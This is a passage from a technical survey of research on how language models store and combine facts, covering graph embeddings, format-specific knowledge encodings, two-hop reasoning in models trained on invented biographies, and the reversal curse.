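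| Question | Lookup table | One-number map |
|---|---|---|
| Are Ash and Elm neighbours? | Yes | Probably (score 0.34) |
| Are Ash and Oak neighbours? | No | Wrongly suggests that they are (score 0.42) |
| Which neighbour of Hub is on the way to Oak? | Ash, but only after looking up Oak's neighbour Elm and then Elm's neighbour Ash | Ash, after one comparison (0.42 against −0.42) |

One step is enough to answer the question about the route from the map, but the map is imprecise about details. Using more numbers per station also makes it possible to distinguish Elm from Oak.

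Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested models on much larger graphs of this kind, in which many separate paths of equal length start at one root. They trained transformers on every link in the graph, in both directions. They also trained them to name the first step from the root towards a given end point, using 75% of the paths, and then tested them on the rest. Accuracy was as high as 100% on graphs of up to 50,000 points. Guessing on a graph with a thousand paths would be right 0.1% of the time.

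This success would be surprising if the model used a lookup table. The paths were six to ten steps long, so the model would have to chain up to ten lookups before answering. It would also have to learn this without any reward for getting part of the chain right, so the training needed should grow exponentially with path length. Models with frozen random embeddings, which cannot form a map, did fail. Transformers also fail when the graph is in the prompt instead of the weights, even if the graph is tiny.

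The embeddings suggest how the successful models found paths. The embedding of a path's end point was closer to that of the same path's first point than to those of other paths' first points. This held even in models trained only on single links, with no questions about paths. After some fine-tuning on first steps, these models could also find paths that were not in the fine-tuning data.

Training on the links in both directions was essential for the large graphs, but ordinary text often states a relation in only one direction.

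### What explains the map

Noroozizadeh and colleagues rejected several obvious explanations for why a network forms a map instead of a lookup table. On small graphs, the same networks memorised every link by lookup when their embeddings were frozen, so a lookup table does fit. Training also found a lookup table faster on these graphs, in two steps compared with about a hundred for a map. A map isn't much more compact either, since a lookup table needs at most twice the storage for graphs with about as many links as points.

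They found a partial answer in a simpler network modelled on Node2Vec, an older method for placing the points of a graph in space. This network has only embeddings, so it cannot hold a lookup table, and its maps were tidier than those of the transformers. The maps also followed the leading eigenvectors of the graph. Each eigenvector here gives every point a number, and in the leading ones these numbers change as gradually as possible from neighbour to neighbour. The numbers on the railway map, which fall steadily from Oak to Dune, are an example. Gradual patterns like this reflect the layout of the whole graph rather than the local detail captured by patterns that jump between neighbours.

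Training tends to favour the gradual patterns, which is known as spectral bias. Earlier theories attributed this to some pressure to compress information, such as embeddings too small to hold everything. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed it even when each embedding had more numbers than the graph had points. They describe how the gradual patterns come to dominate during training but do not fully prove it. They also leave open why transformers favour a map when they could use a lookup table. They conjecture that transformers use a mixture of both, in proportions that nobody can yet measure or control. Their work covers only small and medium-sized models and artificial graphs, and they caution that extending it to natural language is far from straightforward.

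Maps do not always form. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small transformers on graphs of 60 points until the models named a correct neighbour at least 99.9% of the time. The correlation between distances among hidden states and distances in the graph was about 0.04 for chains and rings, but 0.63 for irregular graphs that combine local links with a few long-range ones. Reddy et al. attribute the difference to symmetry, arguing that when many points play interchangeable roles, many different arrangements solve the task equally well, so training does not favour a map.

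The result for rings is hard to interpret because the links ran one way. Going from one point to the next takes one step, but going back takes 59. The distance between two hidden states is the same in both directions, so even a perfect circle would show zero correlation between distance and number of steps if every pair counts both ways. Chains don't have this problem, and Reddy and colleagues report that the overall pattern also holds with two-way links. Their results therefore still challenge those of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, who found maps in a variety of small graphs. The reason for the difference is not yet clear.

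### Separate encodings for separate question formats

Calderon and colleagues found that a model may recall a fact in one question format but not in another. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, investigated whether the network also encodes the fact separately for each format. Their formats included open, fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

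The researchers first followed 230 facts through the training of two OLMo 3 models. If a model uses the same stored copy of a fact for every format, then a model that can retrieve the fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it can handle. The smaller model failed to do so in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and the larger model failed about as often. Some of these failures may simply reflect weak ability in a format, since a model counted as able to handle a format once it could retrieve a quarter of the facts in it.

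Next they searched other models for the parts that support each combination of fact and format, such as the capital of France in open questions. For each combination, they trained a mask, which selects some of the network's neurons and attention heads. The training pushed the mask towards four goals:

- Switching off the selected parts should make the model lose the fact in that format.
- The selected parts should be able to restore the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced "France" in the question with meaningless letters and copied in the activity that the selected parts had shown for the original question.
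- Neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
- The mask should select as few parts as possible.

Such masks exist. For the official languages of countries in OLMo 2 7B, switching off the parts a mask selected reduced accuracy on the intended combination of fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. Copying in the activity recovered at least 69% of the accuracy lost to the meaningless letters. The researchers measured all these effects on wordings they had not used to train the masks.

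The encodings may still overlap. The third goal steers a mask away from any part that several formats share, so shared parts could exist without appearing in any mask. The masks also cover only neurons and attention heads, not embeddings. A model could therefore store one map of its entities, as in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' experiments, and read it with different parts for different formats.

To measure how far the encodings overlap, Elhelo and colleagues defined an entanglement score for each fact $f$ and format $t$:

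$$\mathrm{Ent}(f,t) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[(1-\Delta_{\text{target}}) + \Delta_{\text{other facts}} + \Delta_{\text{other formats}}\right].$$

Each $\Delta$ is the effect on accuracy of switching off the selected parts. Suppose accuracy falls by 80% on the target, and changes by 4% on other facts and 6% on other formats. The score is then (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.10. A score of zero means that the researchers can remove the fact from one format without side effects. (Whether overlap inside a network predicts the side effects of knowledge editing is a separate question.)

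The average score was 0.11 for formats in which the model has to produce the answer and 0.21 for those in which it only has to recognise it. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that recognition formats are more entangled. But a mask that has no effect scores 0.33, so a high score can also mean that the mask failed to remove the fact. Guessing may also raise recognition scores, because a model that has lost a fact still gets about half of the true/false questions right. Unless the score corrects for this, even a perfect mask would score about 0.17 on those questions, compared with 0 on open questions.

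Chain of thought made the models less dependent on any one encoding. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off the encoding for the question's own format reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Of the encodings for other formats, the most damaging one to switch off reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% with reasoning. A model that reasons in writing seems to draw on encodings from several formats. If engineers delete a fact in only one format, a user may still recover it by asking in another format or by letting the model reason.

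### Having a structure and using it

Someone with access to a network's internals can sometimes recover a fact that the model does not state. If they can apply a formula to a hidden state and get "London" while the model answers "Oslo", the model's answer does not hide London from them. Similarly, if they see that the embeddings of the stations Oak and Ash are close together, they can infer that the two are on the same line, even though no training text mentioned them together.

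In both cases, however, a person makes the inference. Even if researchers can read Ron's parents from his hidden state and Ginny's parents from hers, this doesn't show that the network compares them when a user asks whether the two are siblings. To find out, the researchers could change the parents in Ginny's hidden state and see whether the answer about siblings changes. Hernandez and colleagues' experiment with Miles Davis has this form, but it tested only whether the model would report the changed attribute, not anything that follows from it. For the five pretrained models they examined, Ravfogel and colleagues showed only that a formula can read the attributes, not that the models use them in this form.

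There is stronger evidence that the route-finding models use their embeddings, since they failed when they could not adjust them. A more direct test would be to move Oak's embedding to the other line and see whether the model then names Bay as the first step.

Closeness on a map is also a weak basis for most inferences about the real world. The railway has only one kind of link, but the Weasley graph has more than one, and Ginny is close to both her brother and her husband. To tell the brother from the husband, a model would need to encode the kinds of links along each path as well as the distance.

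Facts can also be recovered from a model that has not organised them into a structure. Reddy and colleagues' models memorised chains of 60 points without forming a map, so their hidden states revealed almost nothing about which points were far apart. But anyone who knew the starting point could reconstruct the whole chain by asking the model 59 times which point comes next.

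## Models trained from scratch on invented facts

A model trained on the web may have memorised the answer to a two-hop question. To rule this out, researchers train small models from scratch on text about people who do not exist. Suppose one passage states that Marcus Halloway's friend is Delia Crane and another states that Delia Crane was born in Ashford, but no passage mentions Marcus and Ashford together. A model that correctly answers "Where was Marcus Halloway's friend born?" cannot have memorised the answer to that question. A program assigns the facts at random, so the researchers know how often a guess would be right.

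### Invented biographies

An early example is the set of 100,000 synthetic biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used in Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023). Each biography gives a person's date and city of birth, university, major, employer and place of work. For instance, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

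The models could reliably answer simple questions only if the training text included paraphrases of the biographies. They answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly when trained on one biography per person with the sentences always in the same order, and 96.6% when trained on five differently worded biographies per person with the sentences shuffled. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that paraphrasing ties each fact more closely to the person's name. Without it, a model may learn to predict a person's employer from the sentences that always come before the employer is named.

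Even models that could recall the facts were poor at using them to answer other questions. Asking whether Anya was born in an even month takes two hops, from Anya to October and from October to "even". Models that could recall everyone's birth month perfectly still failed at this after 25,000 practice questions, unless they wrote down the month first. They also failed to compare two people, for example by the ranking of their universities. With 100 possible values to rank, they did barely better than guessing after 2.5 million practice questions. Practice with written steps did not help them answer when they had to skip those steps.

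The difficulty seems specific to stored facts. GPT-4 could tell at once whether the sum of two small numbers in its prompt was even, but in 2023 it failed similar questions about celebrities' birth dates.

Inverse search means finding a person from their attributes, as in "Who was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton?" Accuracy on such questions was close to 0% whatever the training method or model size, unless the training text also gave the attributes before the name. The "reversal curse" is a closely related failure. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot serve as databases, although someone with a list of the names could ask the model for each person's birth date and search the answers.

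### People who appear in composed sentences

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, extended these biographies to test two-hop questions. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a friend and an enemy. For half the people, the exposed group, the training text also contained sentences that join two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." The other half had only ordinary biographies. Their friends and enemies came from the same half, so nobody in that half appeared in a joined fact, even as the person linking the two facts.

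A small GPT-2-style model trained without any joined sentences answered 97% of questions about single facts but about 1% of two-hop questions. It named the right friend or enemy about 86% of the time and the right birth city 92% of the time. If these errors are independent, asking the model who Marcus's friend is, and then separately where that friend was born, would give the right city about 79% of the time.

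Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of adding text about the exposed group. The formats varied in whether they used sentences or triples, and in whether they named the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). The researchers fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the exposed group. They tested it on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed people, always without chain of thought.

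| Text added about the exposed group | Exposed, single facts | Exposed, two hops | Unexposed, single facts | Unexposed, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Joined sentences, bridge unnamed | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Joined sentences, bridge named | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Joined triples, bridge unnamed | 96% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Joined triples, bridge named | 97% | 2% | 37% | 2% |
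| Joined triples, both versions | 98% | 69% | 48% | 1% |
| Joined sentences, both versions | 89% | 68% | 79% | 1% |
| Joined sentences and triples, both versions | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |
| All of these formats | 98% | 71% | 80% | 1% |

No format helped with the unexposed people. In some formats, the models also forgot many single facts about them, probably because joined text made up 70% of the training mix. But forgetting does not explain the failure, because even on questions where a model retained both single facts, it answered 0% correctly for unexposed people, compared with up to 60% for the exposed group. A small Llama-style model showed the same pattern.

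The 76% for exposed people is harder to interpret because the models may have memorized the answers. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of the fine-tuning, but apparently did not keep the matching sentences out of the earlier training text. A model trained on "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" can answer the question from memory. This would also explain why sentences that name the bridge did not help, since a model can predict "Ashford" after "Delia Crane was born in" from Delia alone, without learning anything about Marcus. Three-hop questions, which the added text did not answer, stayed at 1% to 2% in every format. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models could not compose facts about unexposed people, but weak evidence that they composed facts about exposed people.

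### Why the second hop fails

The experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* avoids this problem because its two-hop test questions do not appear in training. It also separates the two hops. The researchers generated 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities, with symbols in place of names, and trained a model on every fact individually. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop examples built from only 95% of the facts, called practised facts here. The model saw the other 5%, the isolated facts, only on their own.

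The test questions fall into four groups by the kind of fact each hop requires. The last column gives results for a modified, "looped" model.

| First hop | Second hop | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% | 84% |

The standard model, which had eight layers, first memorised its two-hop training examples. Only much later did it begin to answer new questions that combined practised facts. Later still, it learned to use isolated facts as the first hop, but it never learned to use them as the second hop, even after 3.5 million training steps. Karmim and colleagues' unexposed people belong in the last row of the table.

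To find out why an isolated first hop works, the researchers looked at how the model represents the bridge entity. By layer 5, the hidden state at the first relation encodes this entity. They tested whether the encoding depends on which fact led the model to the entity. Suppose Delia is both Marcus's friend and Nora's enemy. In the question about Marcus's friend, they would replace the layer-5 hidden state with the one that "Nora's enemy" produces and check whether the model still answers "Ashford".

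Early in training, this replacement usually led to a wrong answer. Replacements taken from practised facts worked more often as accuracy on the first row of the table rose, and those taken from isolated facts worked more often as accuracy on the second row rose. So the model gradually comes to represent Delia the same way whichever fact leads to her, and an isolated fact can then serve as the first hop.

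The second hop fails because the model has to look up the second fact in its upper layers, which have learned to retrieve only facts that served as a second hop in training. When a question is directly about Delia's birthplace, the lower layers retrieve Ashford and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. When the question is about the birthplace of Marcus's friend, the lower layers retrieve Delia, so the upper layers have to retrieve her birthplace.

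The researchers confirmed this split between layers by blocking attention between the relation being queried and the word before it, which carries the entity. Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 had only a minor effect on single facts but reduced two-hop accuracy almost to zero. Blocking it in the lower layers reduced accuracy on single facts but left two-hop accuracy almost unchanged.

A model can therefore state a fact when asked directly without being able to use it as the second hop of a two-hop question. This is also relevant to atomic storage, since the model may store a practised fact in two places, one for direct questions and one for two-hop questions.

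### Two ways to repair it

A looped model runs the same layers twice. Here, the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, so the second pass can retrieve any fact that the first pass can. Looping raised accuracy on questions with an isolated second hop from almost nothing to 97% when the first hop was practised and 84% when it was also isolated. Elsewhere the paper gives 60% instead of 84%, probably for a model with fewer layers, since deeper looped models did better. On Wikidata facts written in ordinary language, a looped model scored 79% when the first hop was practised and 66% when it was isolated.

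Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, fixed the failure by changing only the training data. They repeated each individual fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moves the fact to the position of the second hop in a two-hop question. They added no new two-hop examples. A standard model then learned to answer two-hop questions made entirely of isolated facts, eventually with 100% accuracy.

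Venuto and Venuto also removed parts of this training data to see which ones mattered. When only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the model failed. When only some of the isolated facts did, it partially succeeded. Without two-hop examples, it could not compose even the facts it would otherwise have practised in them. They hypothesise that the model learns composition from the two-hop examples and extends it to isolated facts through a format that isolated and practised facts share.

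Venuto and Venuto's result contradicts Karmim and colleagues' strongest claim, that exposure to composed text is necessary for latent composition. Their model could compose isolated facts that had never appeared in a composed example, as long as other facts had and the isolated ones had appeared in the right position. But their model's inputs were short strings of symbols in which the second hop always has the same position, which is not true of ordinary sentences.

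### The identity bridge

Both repairs rely on two-hop examples made from other facts. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found that these examples can be unnecessary in a simple enough world. They trained models on single facts plus an "identity bridge", a set of examples in which the model reads a bridge entity's name and has to repeat it.

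A model needs to learn that the "Delia" it writes and the "Delia" it reads are the same person. In training, "Delia" is an output in "Marcus's friend is Delia" and an input in "Delia was born in Ashford", and neither sentence requires the model to connect the two.

Lin and colleagues analysed this mathematically for a one-layer model that ignores word order. Each word $x_t$ in the question $X$ adds points to every possible answer, and the answer with the most points wins:

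$$f(X) = \sum_t W_{x_t}.$$

Here $W_{x_t}$ is the row of a table $W$ that lists the points from word $x_t$. A stripped-down table with two names and two possible answers shows how the identity bridge works:

| Word in the question | Points for "Delia" | Points for "Ashford" |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | 1 | $x$ |
| Delia | 1 | 1 |

The fact about Marcus's friend sets the first entry in Marcus's row. The fact about Delia's birthplace sets the second entry in hers, and the identity bridge sets the first. No training example sets $x$, the link from Marcus to Ashford. However, training favours tables with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which is a rough measure of how many independent patterns the table contains. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the square of this norm is

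$$4 + (1-x)^2,$$

which is smallest at $x = 1$. The simplest table makes Marcus's row a copy of Delia's, and so links Marcus to Ashford. In the full model, the relations in the question add points to all people or all cities, and Marcus's row determines which city wins.

Without the identity bridge, the entry $y$ for the points that "Delia" gives to itself is also free. The squared norm becomes $4 + (x-y)^2$, so $x = y = 0$ is as good as $x = y = 1$ and nothing favours the link to Ashford.

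Lin and colleagues proved that the full model answers every two-hop question correctly when it has the identity bridge and enough entities, but gets every one wrong without the bridge. Both results assume that each hop has only one relation and that training continues to its mathematical limit.

Lin and colleagues call this solution a shortcut because the model goes directly from Marcus to Ashford without looking up Delia. It does this even though no training text linked Marcus to Ashford. Using invented facts therefore rules out memorised answers, but a correct answer does not show that the model took two separate steps.

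The shortcut works less well in worlds with more relations. With one relation for the first hop, GPT-2 and small models of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma designs were almost perfect, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine. Stronger regularisation, which pushes training towards simpler solutions, recovered much of the lost accuracy. In Venuto and Venuto's world, with 20 relations, the identity bridge alone produced no composition.

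In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) proved a similar pair of results by treating two-hop questions as analogies. If "Marcus" and "Delia" both lead to the answer "Delia", training gives them similar internal representations. Whatever the model then learns about Delia carries over to Marcus. In their simplified model, which has one attention layer followed by one linear layer, the identity bridge is enough for perfect two-hop accuracy, and without it the model does no better than guessing. The proofs assume that training adjusts the layers one after the other, that the words start with unrelated embeddings, and that the identity examples and first-hop facts are frequent enough. A standard GPT-2 behaved much as predicted, reaching 99.7% accuracy with the bridge and 0% without it.

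However, their test question leaves out the first relation. In the running example, it would ask for Marcus's birthplace and count "Ashford", his friend's birthplace, as correct. This works only because Marcus has no birthplace in their data. In Karmim and colleagues' world he has one, and a model that confused him with his friend would give wrong answers about him.

The analogy theory fits statistical inference better. If chairs and sofas are both for resting, and sofas are furniture, then chairs are probably furniture too. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on symbolic versions of such facts. It drew the expected conclusion every time when it learned all the facts together, or learned the shared property before the category. When it learned the shared property last, it succeeded only 0.7% of the time, even though it had learned the same facts.

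The proofs that an identity bridge is necessary apply only to simplified settings. The looped models and Venuto and Venuto's models composed facts without one, although they had two-hop examples. Ordinary text may also teach models something equivalent, because it often requires them to repeat a name.

### Training on every word

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out another difference between the models in controlled studies and real language models. Controlled studies often train a model to predict only the answer, whereas a real language model learns to predict every word. Predicting every word can conflict with latent composition. After "Marcus's friend's", latent composition requires the network to represent the friend, Delia, but next-token training requires it to predict the next word, such as "birthplace".

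The comparison between the two kinds of training used two separate worlds of 500 entities each. The models learned all the single facts about both worlds but saw two-hop sentences about only one of them. They then had to answer two-hop questions about the other world, where both hops relied on facts they had seen only in isolation.

Standard and looped models both failed, never exceeding 1.2% with either kind of training. The looped model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* succeeded, but it had about seven two-hop examples for every practised fact, whereas Zhang and Chen's models had two, or four in a follow-up. Sharing weights between layers may therefore work only if two-hop examples are plentiful.

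Zhang and Chen then designed Baton, a family of looped models that do succeed with few examples. After the first pass, a Baton model converts its prediction of the bridge entity back into that entity's ordinary embedding, so the second pass can use it as if "Delia" had been in the question. This resembles chain of thought, except that the model does not output the name.

When trained only on answers, the most reliable version reached 99% on average over six runs and stayed there. When trained to predict every word (next-token training), it learned to compose facts and then partly lost the ability. Its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and ended at 49%, with final results ranging from 14% to 86%. Another version scored almost 100% with answer-only training and 0% with next-token training. It had to find the bridge entity at the same point where next-token training made it predict the next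 relation.

At the end of training, the models whose two-hop accuracy had declined still answered every question about single facts correctly. In nearly all runs, the first hop still found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the two-hop questions, and inserting the correct bridge entity by hand improved accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. So most of the decline in accuracy came from the second hop.

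One possible cause was that the models had learned accidental patterns in the training set, such as which relations happened to follow "Marcus's friend's". To test this, Zhang and Chen trained the models to match the probabilities that an ideal predictor would assign to those words, instead of the words themselves. Accuracy peaked higher, at 93%, but still fell to 58%. When they also trained the models on only the answer in two-hop sentences, accuracy stayed at 99% to 100%. Training on the other words in these sentences therefore causes the decline, though Zhang and Chen do not know how.

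### Two hops with the facts in the prompt

The tests so far all require a model to retrieve facts from its weights. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* reports a two-hop test in which the facts are in the prompt, so it tests composition but not stored knowledge. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and matches each of three others to one of the first three born in the same year. The model must then immediately give the birth year of one of the second three.

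The study trained 64 models, with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters (the individual weights), from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of web text. If the prompt stated the requested birth year directly, every model was at least 99% accurate. On the two-hop question, most models scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, which is also what a model would score by ruling out one year and guessing between the other two. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage.

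These failures apparently occurred because the models had not learned to make one lookup depend on the result of another. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* attributes the failures it studied to upper layers that had never learned to retrieve the isolated facts. That explanation does not apply here, because every layer of a transformer can use attention to read the facts from the prompt.

The study cites an earlier experiment in which a much smaller transformer, with fewer than 100 million parameters, quickly became almost perfect at following several links in a prompt when its training data contained many examples, so size is not the only obstacle. The study therefore recommends mixing simple multi-step examples into training data from an early stage.

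### From small models to large ones

Success in a small model shows that this kind of network can learn to compose facts, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a different training set might have led to success. In these experiments, researchers turned near-total failure into near-total success by adding placeholders, looping the layers or having the model repeat names.

Karmim and colleagues argue that scale would not help with people who never appear in composed text, because two-hop accuracy stayed at 1% as they increased their models from 124 million to 774 million parameters. However, they trained all three models on the same biographies, whereas large language models are trained on far more varied text. *Physics of Language Models* found the first signs of improvement only at 8 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues note that large pretrained models answer some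 two-hop questions without writing out the steps.

There is some evidence that small experiments can predict the behaviour of larger models. The same 64 training runs tested Canon layers, a modification that passes information directly between neighbouring words. Experiments on models with fewer than 100 million parameters had predicted that Canon layers would help transformers, and they did at every size from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier runs with 1.3 billion parameters and only 100 billion tokens of web text had mostly failed to show the benefit. This supports using small experiments to compare network designs, but it does not show that two-hop scores from small experiments carry over to models trained on the web.

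These results are hard to apply to web-trained models, mainly because real facts don't divide cleanly into those that the training text combines with others and those that it presents alone. Web pages combine facts about a celebrity in many ways, but may never combine the few facts they contain about a private person. If exposure to combined facts matters in large models as it does in small ones, latent composition should work better for the celebrity. For the private person, as for people in Karmim and colleagues' unexposed group, the model would be able to answer separate questions but not combined ones. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long documents that only mention related facts near each other would provide enough exposure.

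## Teaching a trained model new facts and testing what follows from them

The models in the previous section learned only from invented text. Researchers can also start with a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, and fine-tune it on new facts. They then ask about something that follows from those facts but isn't stated in the fine-tuning text. To answer, the model can also use what it learned in pretraining.

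### Naming a city from its distances

*Connecting the Dots*, an early example of this design, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about Paris under the code name "City 50337", such as that it lies 16,900 km from Sydney. A single distance fits a whole circle of places, so it takes several to identify the city. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not copy the location of a neighbour. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that they would not match figures from the web. Four other cities also had code names, and the model saw about 5,000 statements about each of the five.

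When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, without chain of thought, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. On multiple-choice questions about local food, with wrong options from neighbouring countries, they gave the right option an average probability of 57%. The researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model infers a hidden value from many training examples. They tested it on five tasks:

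| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from known cities | The hidden city | Right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of biased coins | Each coin's bias | Answers of 22 out of 24 models leaned towards the right bias, 0.7 or 0.8 |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions, such as $x + 14$ | Each function's definition | Right for most simple functions, weaker for more complex ones |
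| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions without names | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

The coin task requires a model to combine a lot of evidence, since it takes at least 122 flips to tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence.

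The models probably made these inferences during training rather than when they answered. When GPT-3.5 was instead given up to 200 of the same examples in the prompt, without chain of thought, it did worse on every task and essentially failed on three. If it could not work out the city from statements in the prompt, it is unlikely to have done so from remembered statements while answering.

The researchers describe the ability as unreliable. Results varied with the wording of the question and from one training run to the next, especially in the mixture task. Models that had learned two functions separately could barely compose them, beating the baseline by 6%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks it was tested on, but the researchers thought models of that time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

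The study did not examine the inside of the models, but a simple explanation fits the city result. For the model to predict the distances, training has to adjust how it represents "City 50337". The model already represents Paris in a way that helps it estimate how far Paris is from Sydney or Tokyo. Making the new name's representation resemble that of Paris therefore gets thousands of distances roughly right at once, and it also lets the model apply what it knows about Paris's country and food to the new name.

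### The reversal curse

Fine-tuned models can also fail at inferences that look much easier. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They used 30 statements with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. The largest GPT-3 model could answer only in the order it had seen:

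| Order in the training text | Asked for the name | Asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on the name-first statements, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried other models, other training settings and a much larger set of facts. Adding statements about other people in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible, did not help either.

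Berglund and colleagues looked for the same effect in real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It correctly named a parent 79% of the time. Given those parents and asked for the child, it was right 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. The second question covered only pairs GPT-4 had just got right, so the gap is larger than the two figures suggest. The researchers treat this result as tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. Newer models seem to do better, at least on other facts. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recalled only somewhat fewer facts in reverse than in the original direction.

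*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging A and B in "A is B" may not give a valid inverse. For example, "Paris is a city" does not imply that any given city is Paris. This objection does not apply to the invented celebrities, because each description was meant to fit exactly one person.

Several later papers attribute the reversal curse to how models are trained. A model that predicts the next word learns to produce "*Abyssal Melodies*" after "Uriah Hawthorne", but never has to produce the name from the title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model that learns to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every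 text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) applies the identity bridge from the previous section to the same problem.

A model that answers questions about a fact in both directions may still not have connected the two. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared gap-filling training methods on four reversal tests. The methods worked only if training explicitly made the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. The researchers found little sign of a single representation inside the networks that serves both directions, and the evidence fitted a separate entry for each. On this account, the training teaches the model a second fact rather than the ability to infer it from the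 first.

Models can sometimes reverse what they have learned without such a remedy. In the functions task of *Connecting the Dots*, models trained to give a function's output could also find the input from the output. The researchers suggest this worked because the functions were simple and the model already knew how to invert functions of that kind. Pretraining could not help a model get from *Abyssal Melodies* to its composer, because the composer was invented.

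### The same facts in training and in the prompt

Models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared this with fine-tuning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then asked the same questions. On questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model scored almost perfectly with the documents in the prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description.

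Fine-tuning did better when the facts formed part of a larger structure. The researchers replaced the words in a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects with nonsense, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". After fine-tuning on 2,200 short articles about this world, the model did better than chance on reversed statements. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts gave it another way to infer the answer. For example, if one text says that birds include eagles and another mentions that eagles have wings, the second helps to link eagles with birds. Prompting still worked better for reversals and for syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two statements. Both methods did poorly on categories for which the documents stated only one fact.

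Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by putting the documents in a model's prompt, having it write down reversals and other conclusions, and adding these to the fine-tuning text. The fine-tuned model then often did better than a model given the documents in its prompt. This is useful in practice, but much of the inference now happens before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model can learn many of the conclusions directly.

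*Connecting the Dots* found the opposite, that training worked better than prompting, but it used very different tasks. A model that has to identify a city from noisy distances without writing anything down must combine many imprecise numbers, which training can do gradually over thousands of examples. Reversing a statement only involves finding one sentence and reading it the other way round, and attention can do that if the sentence is in the prompt.

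### Joining two new facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether fine-tuned models can combine facts. They invented 693 married couples and two facts about each, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the two facts from separate documents. For 450 couples, training also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without chain of thought. The researchers then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 couples.

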